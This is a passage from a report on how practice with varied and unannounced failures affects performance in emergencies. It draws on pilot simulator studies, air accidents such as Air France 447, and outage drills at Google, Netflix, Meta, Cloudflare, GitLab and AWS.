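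All the pilots began with a briefing on the FAA's recovery procedure and practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. They repeated the last one until they got it right. For the expected stall, the researchers told them it would come as they passed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, the pilots thought they had moved on to an experiment about disorientation. Just before it happened, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle, so they were looking away from the instruments. Both times, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 20, who followed each part of the procedure.

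| Part of the procedure | Stall expected | Stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic thrust first | 11 | 6 |
| Lower the nose before making strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 |
| Keep the nose down enough to stop the stall warning returning | 10 | 5 |
| Use the pitch trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Fourteen pilots followed fewer parts of the procedure when surprised, and none followed more. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of that delay came from looking away. Everyone still recovered safely, but they lost an average of 186 feet more than when they expected the stall.

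The surprise therefore worsened the pilots' technique but didn't make them fail. The pilots weren't fully trained, since only about half of them followed three of the four parts even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the response might have held up better with more thorough practice.

The pilots didn't report significantly more anxiety when surprised, so they probably had trouble switching from one idea of what was happening to another. A real stall would presumably also frighten them. In a more recent simulator experiment, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more severely startled processed information more slowly. David Woods, who has studied how people work with complex machines for over 40 years, told Aviation Week in *Handling Surprises In The Real World* that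 a response taking 5 to 10 seconds in the simulator might take twice as long in a real aircraft.

### Practising with varied failures

The Dutch researchers then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. In an experiment published in 2018, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them hardly knew. Each pilot made 14 practice runs. An engine failed on ten of them and the rudder on the other four.

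Ten pilots practised with predictable failures. The instructor told them what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each one several times before going on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed up the order of the failures for this group and varied the timing, the wind and which engine failed. These pilots learned what the problem was after trying to deal with it.

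Both groups then took the same surprise test at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost most of its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems, but not together, and they had never practised landing with them. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust if the good engine was at high power. To land safely, a pilot had to work out that adding power could make the aircraft roll over.

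| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power in the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to identify the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |

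The difference in landings is large enough to be convincing even with only ten pilots per group. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. The pilots with varied practice also found the events easier to understand.

They were not clearly better at identifying the failures, though. Neither difference in recognition time was statistically significant, and only five of them correctly named the rudder problem, compared with seven in the other group. Their advantage was knowing how to handle the aircraft, even when they couldn't say exactly what had failed.

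The pilots also faced a surprise they hadn't practised, an airspeed reading that gradually fell below the true speed. The varied group identified it in 118 seconds on average and the predictable group in 136 seconds, which was again not a significant difference. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise similar, but it also suggests that varied practice may teach the principles behind the faults it covers without making people much better at handling surprises in general.

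The pilots took the tests straight after about half an hour of practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until the next training session. They also practised and took the tests in the same simulator, so, as with other simulator tests of transfer, the benefit might be smaller in a real aircraft.

### When a stall drill teaches the wrong response

Predictable drills can also do harm if they reward a response that fails in a real emergency. For decades, pilots practised stalls mainly by recovering at the first warning. They added full power and kept the nose roughly where it was, and examiners judged them partly on how little height they lost. This technique can work at low altitude if the engines have power to spare and the wings haven't fully stalled.

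In a full stall, the pilot has to lower the nose so that the wings meet the air at a shallower angle. The aircraft then loses height, which the old drill taught pilots to preserve. Adding power may not be enough, especially at high altitude, where the engines have little thrust in reserve. A pilot could therefore score well in the drill by learning a habit that would prolong a real stall, a problem known as negative training.

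*Rebuilding Stall Defenses* reported that specialists had come to recommend moving the stick or column forward at the first sign of a stall. This contradicted the old technique, which some instructors were still teaching. Pushing the nose down can also feel wrong when it is already low and the aircraft is losing height fast.

In February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. *A sociotechnical systems analysis of aircraft aerodynamic stall events* summarises the official finding that the captain's inappropriate response to the stall warning led to the stall. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses* reports that the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic system designed to prevent the stall. The old drill gave pilots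 little practice in pushing forward, but it didn't teach them to pull back, so it can't fully explain the accident.

US airlines needed better simulators for the full-stall exercises that became compulsory in 2019. The Flight Safety Foundation explained that simulators without the upgrades could only be used for the approach to a stall, and that simulator makers often lacked the data to model what came next. This was the problem Bainbridge described, in which a fault is predictable but its behaviour is poorly known. For the FAA's *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, test pilots who had stalled a real Boeing 737 judged how well several models reproduced the stall.

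Practising a full stall raised a new worry about negative training. Pilots have to ignore warnings to enter the stall, and some training experts feared that this would teach them to ignore alarms on real flights.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues had 40 airline pilots practise recovering from stalls. Half slowed the aircraft themselves and let the warnings build up before recovering. The others started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it began to move. In a surprise stall afterwards, the first group took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond and the second 2.5, so there was no sign that flying past the warnings had taught pilots to ignore them.

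Flying past the warnings may even have helped pilots recognise a stall. On a separate recognition test, the median score was 100% in this group and 83% in the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. Four pilots who had started from the paused simulation mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, but nobody in the other group did. However, the pilots who had flown past the warnings felt more time pressure in the surprise test and lowered the nose less forcefully, perhaps because they had less practice at taking over suddenly.

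Landman and colleagues recommend using both methods. That seems reasonable, but they call the study exploratory because they compared many measures without correcting for the number of tests. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it can't rule out a bad habit forming over years of practice.

### Air France 447 and US Airways 1549

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, records that neither of the two copilots started the procedure for unreliable airspeed, although one of them said they had lost the speed readings. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. It hit the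 sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The copilots had practised the airspeed procedure in a simulator in December 2008 and February 2009. BEA gave more weight to the differences between the exercise and the real failure than to the chance that the copilots had forgotten some of it by June. In training, the instruments disagreed without any warnings, whereas the real failure produced a stream of messages, none of which identified the airspeed problem. The crew also knew the training scenario beforehand, so it couldn't prepare them for being startled.

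Their stall practice was older and even less like the accident. They had learned about stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320, in 1998 and 2004. They practised at about 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and ready to respond. At cruising altitude, a much smaller change in the wing's angle can set off the warning.

When the warning sounded over the Atlantic, the copilot set full power and kept raising the nose. This looks partly like the old drill, but BEA also considered other influences, including a display that may have been directing the copilot to raise the nose. The warning was also misleading once the aircraft was deep in the stall, because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low and started again when the copilot lowered the nose. At least twice, the copilot responded by raising the nose again, which silenced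 the warning.

Other crews might have made some of the same mistakes. At least 13 earlier crews on similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in icing conditions, and none linked the event to the right procedure. The BEA also found that crews tended to dismiss brief stall warnings at cruising altitude as false. The earlier crews survived because they stayed close to their flight path.

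On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines at about 2,800 feet. The crew landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

That crew hadn't rehearsed their emergency either. The airline's simulator exercise for losing both engines started at high altitude, and pilots learned about landing on water in the classroom. The checklist was also designed for a high-altitude failure, so the crew ran out of time to finish it. But they could still use much of their training. The first officer tried to restart the engines while the captain flew the aircraft and looked for somewhere to land. The captain also started the small backup engine in the tail before reaching that step in the checklist, which kept electrical power available.

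The two crews faced different problems, so comparing them doesn't show that the US Airways crew were better at improvising. The US Airways crew knew almost immediately that both engines had failed, and mostly had to adapt what they had learned. The Air France crew first had to work out what was wrong from confusing and sometimes contradictory signals. Geven thought ordinary drills left out this step.

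### Designing drills for surprise

Varying the form of the failure has the best support, based on the difference in landings in the 2018 experiment. But the researchers changed the order, timing, conditions and advance information together, so it isn't clear which mattered most. It probably makes sense to teach the standard response first and vary the failure once people can carry it out. Airlines that use evidence-based training already have room to do this. In code review, trainers could put the same underlying mistake into different parts of a product, where it causes different symptoms.

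There is good evidence for withholding the timing of a failure when testing people. When pilots knew a stall was coming, 16 of 20 lowered the nose first, compared with 6 when they didn't know. An organisation that tests its staff only in announced drills will probably overestimate how ready they are. It could tell them that a drill will happen during the month without giving the day. There is less evidence that withholding the timing improves training by itself, because the 2018 experiment changed so many other things.

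Mixing in non-events, which look suspicious but are fine, has the weakest support. None of these experiments compared training with non-events to training without them. The main argument for including them is that people learn what to expect from a drill. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* notes that pilots in a simulator quickly take the slightest oddity on takeoff for an engine failure, though many other things can go wrong on a real takeoff. In Landman and colleagues' recognition test, 22% of pilots gave the wrong answer when the aircraft was steeply banked but not stalled.

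Non-events also make a test harder to pass by guessing. If a code reviewer gets 20 old changes that all contain serious errors, they can score 100% by rejecting everything. If ten of the changes are sound, the same reviewer still catches every error but also rejects ten good changes, so the organisers can see that the rejections were indiscriminate. An even split makes scoring easy, but serious errors are much rarer in real work, so some sessions should contain very few or none.

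## How do software companies rehearse outages?

Software companies rehearse outages in meetings, on spare copies of their systems and on the live systems that customers are using. They can practise on live systems more easily than an airline or a nuclear plant can, because a large company runs its services from several data centres and can switch one off while the others handle the traffic. But some of these exercises run automatically, so they test the equipment without giving staff any practice.

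### From a conversation to a live shutdown

Talking through an outage touches less of the real system than any other exercise. Teams at Google do this in a game called Wheel of Misfortune, ideally every week. *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a Google training guide for the site reliability engineers (SREs) who keep its services running, describes how one engineer acts as game master and prepares an outage, often a real one from the past. Two colleagues say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. A round takes 30 to 60 minutes.

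Larger versions, known as tabletop exercises, can include lawyers, press officers and senior managers. *Disaster Planning*, by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues, says that an hour-long exercise typically has 10 to 20 decision points, and that decisions should have consequences. For example, if participants shut down a hacked email server, they can't send email for the rest of the session. The paper also recommends that participants carry out some steps, such as contacting the security team, because describing a step is easier than doing it.

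Companies can also practice restoring a backup, which uses real data but doesn't interrupt the live service. A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or need equipment the company no longer owns. Robinson and colleagues therefore advise companies that store backups on tape to keep a matching set of hardware and software, and to run periodic drills in which staff recover and check the data.

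A team can also break a test copy of the system. Google suggests borrowing an installation that isn't serving customers, sending it artificial traffic, and having experienced engineers introduce faults for newer ones to find and repair. The team can also use a test copy to rehearse failover, by cutting off the main machines and moving their work to spares. A test copy is safe, but its settings may differ from those of the live system, much as early nuclear simulators differed from the plants they represented.

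Every quarter, Google's search engineers run a group outage exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" A cluster is a set of machines that work together. Before they damage anything, the participants say what they expect to happen and why. They then impair the cluster one part at a time and compare the results with their predictions.

The most realistic exercises switch off live components. Engineers can start with a single component, using software that returns errors or adds delays to a small share of requests. At the other extreme, Google regularly cuts and restores power to whole data centre buildings to see whether users notice. According to Robinson and colleagues, this also keeps technicians in practice at shutting down and restarting a building.

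### Google's disaster recovery testing

Google's disaster recovery testing programme, DiRT, combines most of these methods. Site reliability engineers founded it in 2006, and it began with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It grew into an annual company-wide event that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff.

*Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes how DiRT works. Krishnan took charge of DiRT about a year after it began. A technical team designs the major tests, judges the ones other teams propose, and causes the larger outages itself. A second team handles the planning and makes sure tests don't conflict. During the event, members of both teams follow every test from a command centre and step in when something goes wrong.

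The rules are fairly simple:

- Engineers from several parts of the company review each test in advance, and each test needs a plan for undoing it. Google now also requires a trial of the undo procedure before large tests, because in one exercise it didn't work, as Google's *Emergency Response* explains.
- A team that knows its service can't survive a test can declare it failed and have it left out, since breaking it would reveal nothing new. No team can declare a pass in advance.
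- The organisers keep some key experts and managers from taking part. Otherwise the person who knows most would probably fix the problem while everyone else watched.
- When something breaks, people concentrate on fixing the fault and don't reprimand whoever was responsible.

DiRT started small, with an overall disaster that was only theoretical. Each team that ran a major public service wrote its own safe test. Krishnan admits that some of these tests weren't very useful, but they got teams to take part. Google's first test of a major outage involved the servers that manage its source code, and it revealed that several critical functions had no spare copy.

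The organisers then simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some teams tried to keep their services running on their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters campus in Mountain View. Losing the data centre also disrupted the systems that check people's identity, which locked most teams out of their workstations. In a later exercise, Google took down several data centre clusters and offices without notice, and staff resolved most of the problems easily.

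Two of the faults that DiRT exposed were in emergency procedures that had seemed adequate. Google had a written plan for communicating in an emergency, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found it the next time, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. In another exercise, a data centre had to run on its generators for a long time and buy diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure. Instead, they found an employee who offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

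The organisers also copy the confusion of real disasters. An engineer who can restart a service in a quiet room may struggle when 50 people want answers at once. Krishnan told Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies*, that Hurricane Sandy had produced a flood of internal email, so in the next exercise incident managers had to handle many questions about flights and expenses from supposedly stranded colleagues. INPO found that drills at Fukushima had lacked this sort of difficulty.

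### Planned outages of a service that rarely fails

Google switches some services off because they are too reliable. One is Chubby, a locking service that helps programs on different machines avoid interfering with one another. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that couldn't work properly without it, and customers noticed when it did fail. Google responded with planned outages of Chubby, which its *Service Level Objectives* calls "overly available".

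The engineers only add downtime when real failures haven't caused enough of it. Suppose Chubby's target is 99.99% availability, which allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. If real failures have used up three minutes, the engineers could take Chubby down for most of the remaining ten. Any team that has started to rely on it too heavily then finds out within a few months, during an outage that Google's staff can end.

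Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, describe a similar exercise with a group of Google servers meant only for testing. The servers could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to start repairing them, yet some experimental services that used them gradually became critical. Google now blocks nearly all access to these servers for several hours every quarter. Their owners send a warning first, exempt a few services, and can lift the block quickly if it causes a major problem. Afterwards they work with the owners of any service that shouldn't have been using the servers to move it elsewhere.

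Bainbridge's irony applies here too, since people stop preparing for a failure they never see. But these outages mostly lead engineers to change their software so that it no longer needs the missing service, and do less to keep anyone in practice at working without the service.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

In 2010 Netflix created Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down parts of its live service at random. InfoQ (2025) also describes Latency Monkey, which adds delays, and Chaos Kong, which simulates failures on the scale of whole data centres. In 2014 Netflix introduced Failure Injection Testing, which gave its engineers more precise control over the failures they simulated.

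The name for this approach is chaos engineering, though a well-run session is closer to a controlled experiment. Suppose Netflix wants to know whether people can still start a film when the service that recommends titles is slow. With invented numbers, the experiment could go like this:

1. **State what normal looks like.** On an ordinary evening, 98% of attempts to start a film succeed.
2. **Predict that it will hold.** The engineers expect the app to show a standard list of popular films if the recommendations are late, so the success rate should stay at about 98%.
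3. **Inject the failure.** They delay the recommendations by two seconds.
4. **Limit the damage.** The delay affects only 1% of viewers, and the engineers compare them with another 1% who have no delay.
5. **Stop if necessary.** If the success rate in the delayed group falls below 97%, the engineers remove the delay immediately.

If the rate drops to 90%, the engineers have found a weakness while it affects few people. If it stays at 98%, they have more reason to trust the system, at least for short delays on an ordinary evening.

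A book on chaos engineering published by O'Reilly distinguishes experiments from tests. A test checks whether a known property is true or false, while an experiment can produce new knowledge about the system. Casey Rosenthal, who managed Netflix's chaos team, drew the same distinction in a webinar hosted by Catchpoint, a monitoring company.

In practice, experiments and tests overlap. If engineers inject the same failure every week and already know the result, they are running a test, even if they call it an experiment. The useful part is predicting the result first, because it's easy to decide afterwards that it was what you expected.

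The prediction can also train people, but only if they make it themselves. In Google's search cluster exercise, any participant can find out that they misunderstood the system. Engineers on call during an automated experiment, such as one at Netflix, may never hear about a failure that the software handled correctly.

### Facebook's weekly drain tests

Facebook (now Meta) made outage exercises routine. Its Maelstrom system "drains" a data centre by redirecting its traffic to other data centres, and later moves the traffic back. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) explains how the system does this without overloading the rest of the network.

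Maelstrom follows a runbook, which lists the tasks and the order in which they must happen. To drain the messaging service, for instance, it directs new sessions elsewhere, waits until the number of existing sessions falls below a set level, and then cuts off the rest, so that fewer people have to reconnect. In one data centre, the runbook for draining all user-facing traffic had 79 tasks and 109 rules about their order. Maelstrom moves the traffic in stages and adjusts the speed according to the health of the data centres receiving it. If a task takes unusually long, Maelstrom alerts an operator.

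Facebook ran drain tests on live traffic every week, often more than once, and users weren't supposed to notice them. Each time, it chose the data centre it had tested least recently, and it varied the time of day.

The first tests involved only the web servers but took more than 10 hours and were interrupted many times when engineers discovered unknown dependencies or caused failures. By 2018 Maelstrom covered hundreds of services and could drain all user-facing traffic from any data centre in less than 40 minutes.

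Some of this improvement came from correcting the runbooks. In one test, web traffic returned to a data centre at minute 55, before a service it depended on was running again. Errors rose with the traffic and continued until an operator restored the service at minute 375. Facebook then added the dependency to the runbook and improved its error monitoring. Before regular testing began, outdated tools had often delayed the response to real disasters.

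Facebook had also used Maelstrom in more than 100 real incidents by 2018. Veeraraghavan and colleagues describe these as data centre outages in their summary, but elsewhere they also count software failures in individual services. They say that only a handful of incidents a year knocked out one or more whole data centres, so most of the 100 were probably smaller.

Every quarter, Facebook ran a tougher exercise, called a storm test, to check that all its products could work after the total loss of one data centre. Besides moving user traffic, the company drained the traffic between internal services, stopped copying data, and cut the data centre off from the network.

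Veeraraghavan and colleagues compare storm tests to DiRT and to Amazon's GameDay. Many software companies hold "game days", in which staff gather at a planned time to deal with a deliberate failure. Amazon's version took place every year and lasted several days. Amazon fully disconnected or shut down at least one data centre, and staff had to detect the problem, bring in the right people and recover.

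### Testing the system or practising the people

An outage exercise can test equipment, improve instructions or give people practice, and success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. During Google's earthquake exercise, the system that tracked internal approvals moved successfully to another site, but it was useless because all the critical approvers were at the disconnected headquarters. They were also the only people who could change who the approvers were. Similarly, a company that switches smoothly from one AI code reviewer to another has tested its failover, but it doesn't know whether its engineers could review the code themselves.

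The table compares the main types of exercise.

| Exercise | Does it test the equipment? | Can it improve the instructions? | Who gets practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of Misfortune | No | Yes, if players use the real ones | On-call engineers, mainly in diagnosis |
| Restoring a backup | Yes | Yes | Whoever restores it, or nobody if software does |
| Automated chaos experiment | Yes | Yes, if it reveals a weakness | Nobody, unless the system fails to cope |
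| Maelstrom drain test | Yes | Yes | Nobody, unless something goes wrong |
| DiRT | Yes | Yes | Engineers, managers and support staff |

Facebook still needed skilled operators. Its engineers had hoped to automate disaster response completely, but found human judgement too hard to turn into software. In a real incident, an operator might have to choose between draining a data centre and reversing a recent software change, or decide whether to override one of Maelstrom's safety checks. Operators don't practise these decisions in a drain test, because they only receive an alert if something unexpected happens.

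As automated tests improve, they give people less practice. Facebook's engineers must have learned a lot from the early tests, which took more than 10 hours and kept going wrong. A test that finishes in 40 minutes without anyone's help is much better for users, but engineers learn very little from it. Similarly, Sachto, Walcer and Yang (2022) report in *Anatomy of an Incident* that Google once considered some DiRT tests too risky to run, but has since fixed the underlying problems so thoroughly that the tests are now automated and "considered uninteresting".

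*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes Belljar, Meta's set of tools for restarting basic software when the system that normally starts it is down. Meta's engineers eventually needed Belljar when a faulty update made that system shut down something it depended on. They got everything running again, and only one data centre was affected.

Automation continuously checked Meta's recovery tools, so the company had good reason to think they would work. But major outages were so rare that people seldom used the tools, and Lopreiato and colleagues worried that engineers would lack the confidence or skill to use them correctly under stress. Meta therefore required regular team drills, in which engineers practice recovery scenarios with Belljar when nothing is at stake, so that they know the steps in a real emergency.

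This is sensible, and it fits the evidence that people forget procedures quickly. But Lopreiato and colleagues don't report the interval between drills or how well people perform in them. Meta could time each team and count its mistakes to see whether both increase as the gap between drills grows. Meta should also vary the scenarios, which helped the pilots who practised engine and rudder failures.

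Google noticed the same weakness after a faulty update took down many of its services. *Emergency Response* reports that the backup tools worked well, but that engineers needed to know them better and test them more routinely.

Google's *Being On-Call* warns of "operational underload", in which engineers who look after a quiet system become overconfident or underconfident and discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. It recommends keeping teams small enough for each engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, and using the Wheel of Misfortune and DiRT drills for further practice. The nuclear industry similarly combines minimum shifts with simulator training.

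Time on call isn't necessarily practice, though. Google wants a typical day on call to have no incidents, so an engineer could meet the minimum for a year without handling a serious one. Google nevertheless claims in its training guide that real outages will "always be more beneficial" for learning than hypothetical ones. That may be true for an engineer who handles a real outage and discusses it afterwards, but the outage can't help colleagues who weren't on call that week. And the doctors who had rehearsed cardiac arrests did better than those with an extra year on the wards.

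Companies that already run automated tests could use some of them to train people. Once a month, an engineer could run a drain test by hand, with the automation ready to take over if they made a serious mistake. A colleague could hide one piece of information the engineer would normally rely on, such as which service is failing, so that the engineer also has to work out what is wrong.

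## Have outage exercises helped in real outages?

Outage exercises have helped in several real outages, mostly by exposing faulty equipment in time for engineers to fix it. There is much less evidence that practised staff recovered faster than unpractised staff would have. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies' own incident reports, which rarely separate the effect of fixing equipment from the effect of practising staff.

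### Meta's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Meta's staff ran a command to check the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected every data centre instead. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that a program meant to block such mistakes had a bug. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours. Employees couldn't get into their offices or use the normal security login, which slowed the recovery. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the outage also affected the internal tools engineers use every day.

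Meta's storm drills helped it restore services after this outage, although it had never run a drill in which it lost the whole backbone. The drills had taken services, data centres and whole regions offline, so engineers had experience of bringing large systems back. They needed that experience because power consumption at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged equipment. Data Centre Review's *Facebook outage caused by routine maintenance error* (2021) quotes Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, who credited the drills with giving staff the confidence and experience to increase the load carefully. Services came back without another system-wide failure.

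Janardhan's statement is the most direct claim from any of these companies that practice helped staff in a real outage. It is plausible, because people were managing the restart. But there was no team that hadn't practised to compare them with, and after six hours offline Meta had a reason to stress how well it had prepared.

Google had a similar problem with access in February 2017, when a fault logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Its teams had expected to coordinate their response over Google's own chat and video, according to *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues. Teams can't find this kind of weakness in a drill that leaves everyone's login and chat working.

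### Two power failures at the same data centre

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Its customers change their settings through systems that run mainly in three data centres in Oregon. The largest of the three lost power on 2 November 2023.

Before the outage, Cloudflare had tested switching off each of its two smaller data centres, and both together. It had also switched off the part of the largest one that shared critical work with the others, but Prince (2023) admitted in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that it had never switched off the whole site. Two log-processing systems ran only at that site, and some services that should have survived turned out to depend on them.

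About two hours after the power failed, Cloudflare decided to move the affected services to backup sites in Europe. When the first services started there, repeated requests overwhelmed them until engineers limited the traffic. Some newer products took longer to restore because nobody had fully tested a recovery plan for them.

Cloudflare then moved all its non-critical engineering effort to reliability. In February 2024 it ran a "cut test" to check that services would switch automatically to the remaining data centres. On 26 March the same site lost all power again. The table draws on Prince's account and on *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024).

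| | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers could change their settings again | After about 6 hours | After 7 minutes |
| Sending logs to customers | Unavailable for most of the outage | Worked from Oregon |
| Traffic analytics fully restored | After about 41 hours | Later the same day |
| Restarting the data centre from cold | About 72 hours | About 10 hours |

The seven-minute recovery needed no human help. More than 100 databases moved to the other sites automatically, after over a year of engineering work and weekly failover tests. The February exercise also contributed directly by exposing a flaw in the Oregon system for sending logs. Engineers fixed it, and the system worked in March. This is good evidence that exercises improve equipment but little evidence about fallback skill, because the main services no longer needed any.

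Practice could have mattered more in the cold restart. In November engineers had to rebuild the servers that configure all the others, which took three hours, and then rebuild thousands more in the right order. By March they had done this once in a real outage, but they also had better procedures and may have faced an easier failure, so we can't tell how much their experience helped. The 72-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Prince's first account, in which every service was back after about 41 hours, including a night when most of the staff rested. The longer figure may include servers that came back after the services did.

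The least prepared people seem to have been the staff of Flexential, the company that runs the building. Its employees told Prince unofficially that the overnight shift consisted of security staff and one technician who had been in the job for a week. Someone had to restart the generators by hand, which took about an hour, and the system controlling access to them had no battery power. Cloudflare's exercises couldn't have prepared Flexential's staff.

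Practice at losing a data centre also didn't prepare Cloudflare for its next major failures. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions set off a worldwide outage by producing a data file that Cloudflare's software couldn't handle (Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). At the time, the company sent such files to its whole network at once. A second worldwide outage followed on 5 December.

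Cloudflare controls access to its own systems with its own security products, so a network-wide outage can lock out the engineers who need to fix it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it gave them few tools. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes how the company set up backup access to 18 important services, tried it in small teams, and then held a drill for more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. The drill gave people practice as well as testing the equipment, but Cloudflare didn't publish how quickly participants got in or how many failed.

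### Recovery plans that nobody had tried

On 31 January 2017, GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost data while engineers were trying to rebuild a standby database that had fallen behind the main one. The tool copying data from the main database appeared to hang. An engineer thought leftover files on the standby might be the cause and tried to wipe them, but wiped the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped the deletion after a second or two, when about 300 GB had already gone.

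Several of GitLab's recovery methods were unavailable. The standby was already empty. The daily backups didn't exist, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and failed every time. The program emailed error messages, but the receiving server rejected them. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough.

Luckily, an engineer had copied the database about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because it was on slow, cheap storage. GitLab permanently lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) says the company hadn't tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

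One attempt to restore a backup would have shown GitLab that the files were missing. Practice might also have prevented the deletion. The copying tool normally shows no output while it waits to start. GitLab's instructions didn't mention this, and another engineer who knew it wasn't there. Someone who had rebuilt the standby a few times would probably have recognised the lack of output as normal. GitLab now tests restoring its databases every day and uses game days to time each recovery procedure.

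South Korea's government had a more basic problem, because most of its systems had no spare to switch to. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper by the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), says that a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon stopped 709 government systems on 26 September 2025. Full recovery took 95 days. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that only 28 of the 647 systems in an earlier count had backup servers ready to take over. None of the 96 systems that the fire destroyed had such servers.

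State auditors blamed the fire on unlicensed subcontractors who worked without safety measures. They also found that the data centre had refused a fire safety inspection and underestimated the damage (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). Better-drilled staff might have responded faster at first, but they couldn't have moved work to backup servers where none existed. Either a drill or a list of which systems had backups would have revealed that gap.

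An untried recovery step can also make an outage worse. When YouTube went down worldwide for 15 minutes in 2016, engineers used a risky method to reduce the load on its servers. It didn't fix the problem and caused failures to spread through the system. Walcer and colleagues concluded that engineers should test such methods beforehand to check that they work and that staff know how to use them.

### Recovering without a procedure

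Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, had to improvise during its outage of 19–20 October 2025. Two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services need. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand. They found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure.

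This caused a second problem in EC2, the service that rents out computers. The system that manages EC2's physical machines had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all. There were so many that connections expired before it could finish, so it kept queuing more attempts. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) acknowledges that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited new work and restarted some of the managing machines at 4:14 a.m. All the connections were back by 5:28, but EC2 didn't recover fully until 1:50 p.m.

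The engineers succeeded without a rehearsed response, which fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies for unforeseen faults. Reducing the load and clearing the queue makes sense for many overloaded systems. A drill on overload might have led them to it sooner, but AWS didn't say in its account what they had practised. AWS planned new tests for this recovery process, which should catch future faults in the software but won't necessarily give anyone practice.

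A service can still fail after a successful failover. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information then returned invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

Meta's engineers were better prepared when they needed Belljar, because they already had the right tools. The scheduler, which normally starts Meta's software, was down, so they couldn't reverse the faulty update in the usual way. They moved users' traffic to other data centres and worked out which machines had been running the scheduler. Then they used the tools to start it with the faulty code turned off. Once it was running, it restarted everything else, and they could remove the update normally.

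Lopreiato and colleagues say the incident would have been substantially worse if Meta hadn't built and tested these tools beforehand. That is probably right, since engineers would otherwise have had to invent a way to restart the scheduler during the outage. Most users had only a short interruption, but this was partly because Meta releases updates in stages and could redirect traffic quickly. The tested tools clearly helped. It is unclear whether the mandatory team drills did, because Lopreiato and colleagues don't report whether they began before the incident or because of it. They also don't report how long the repair took.

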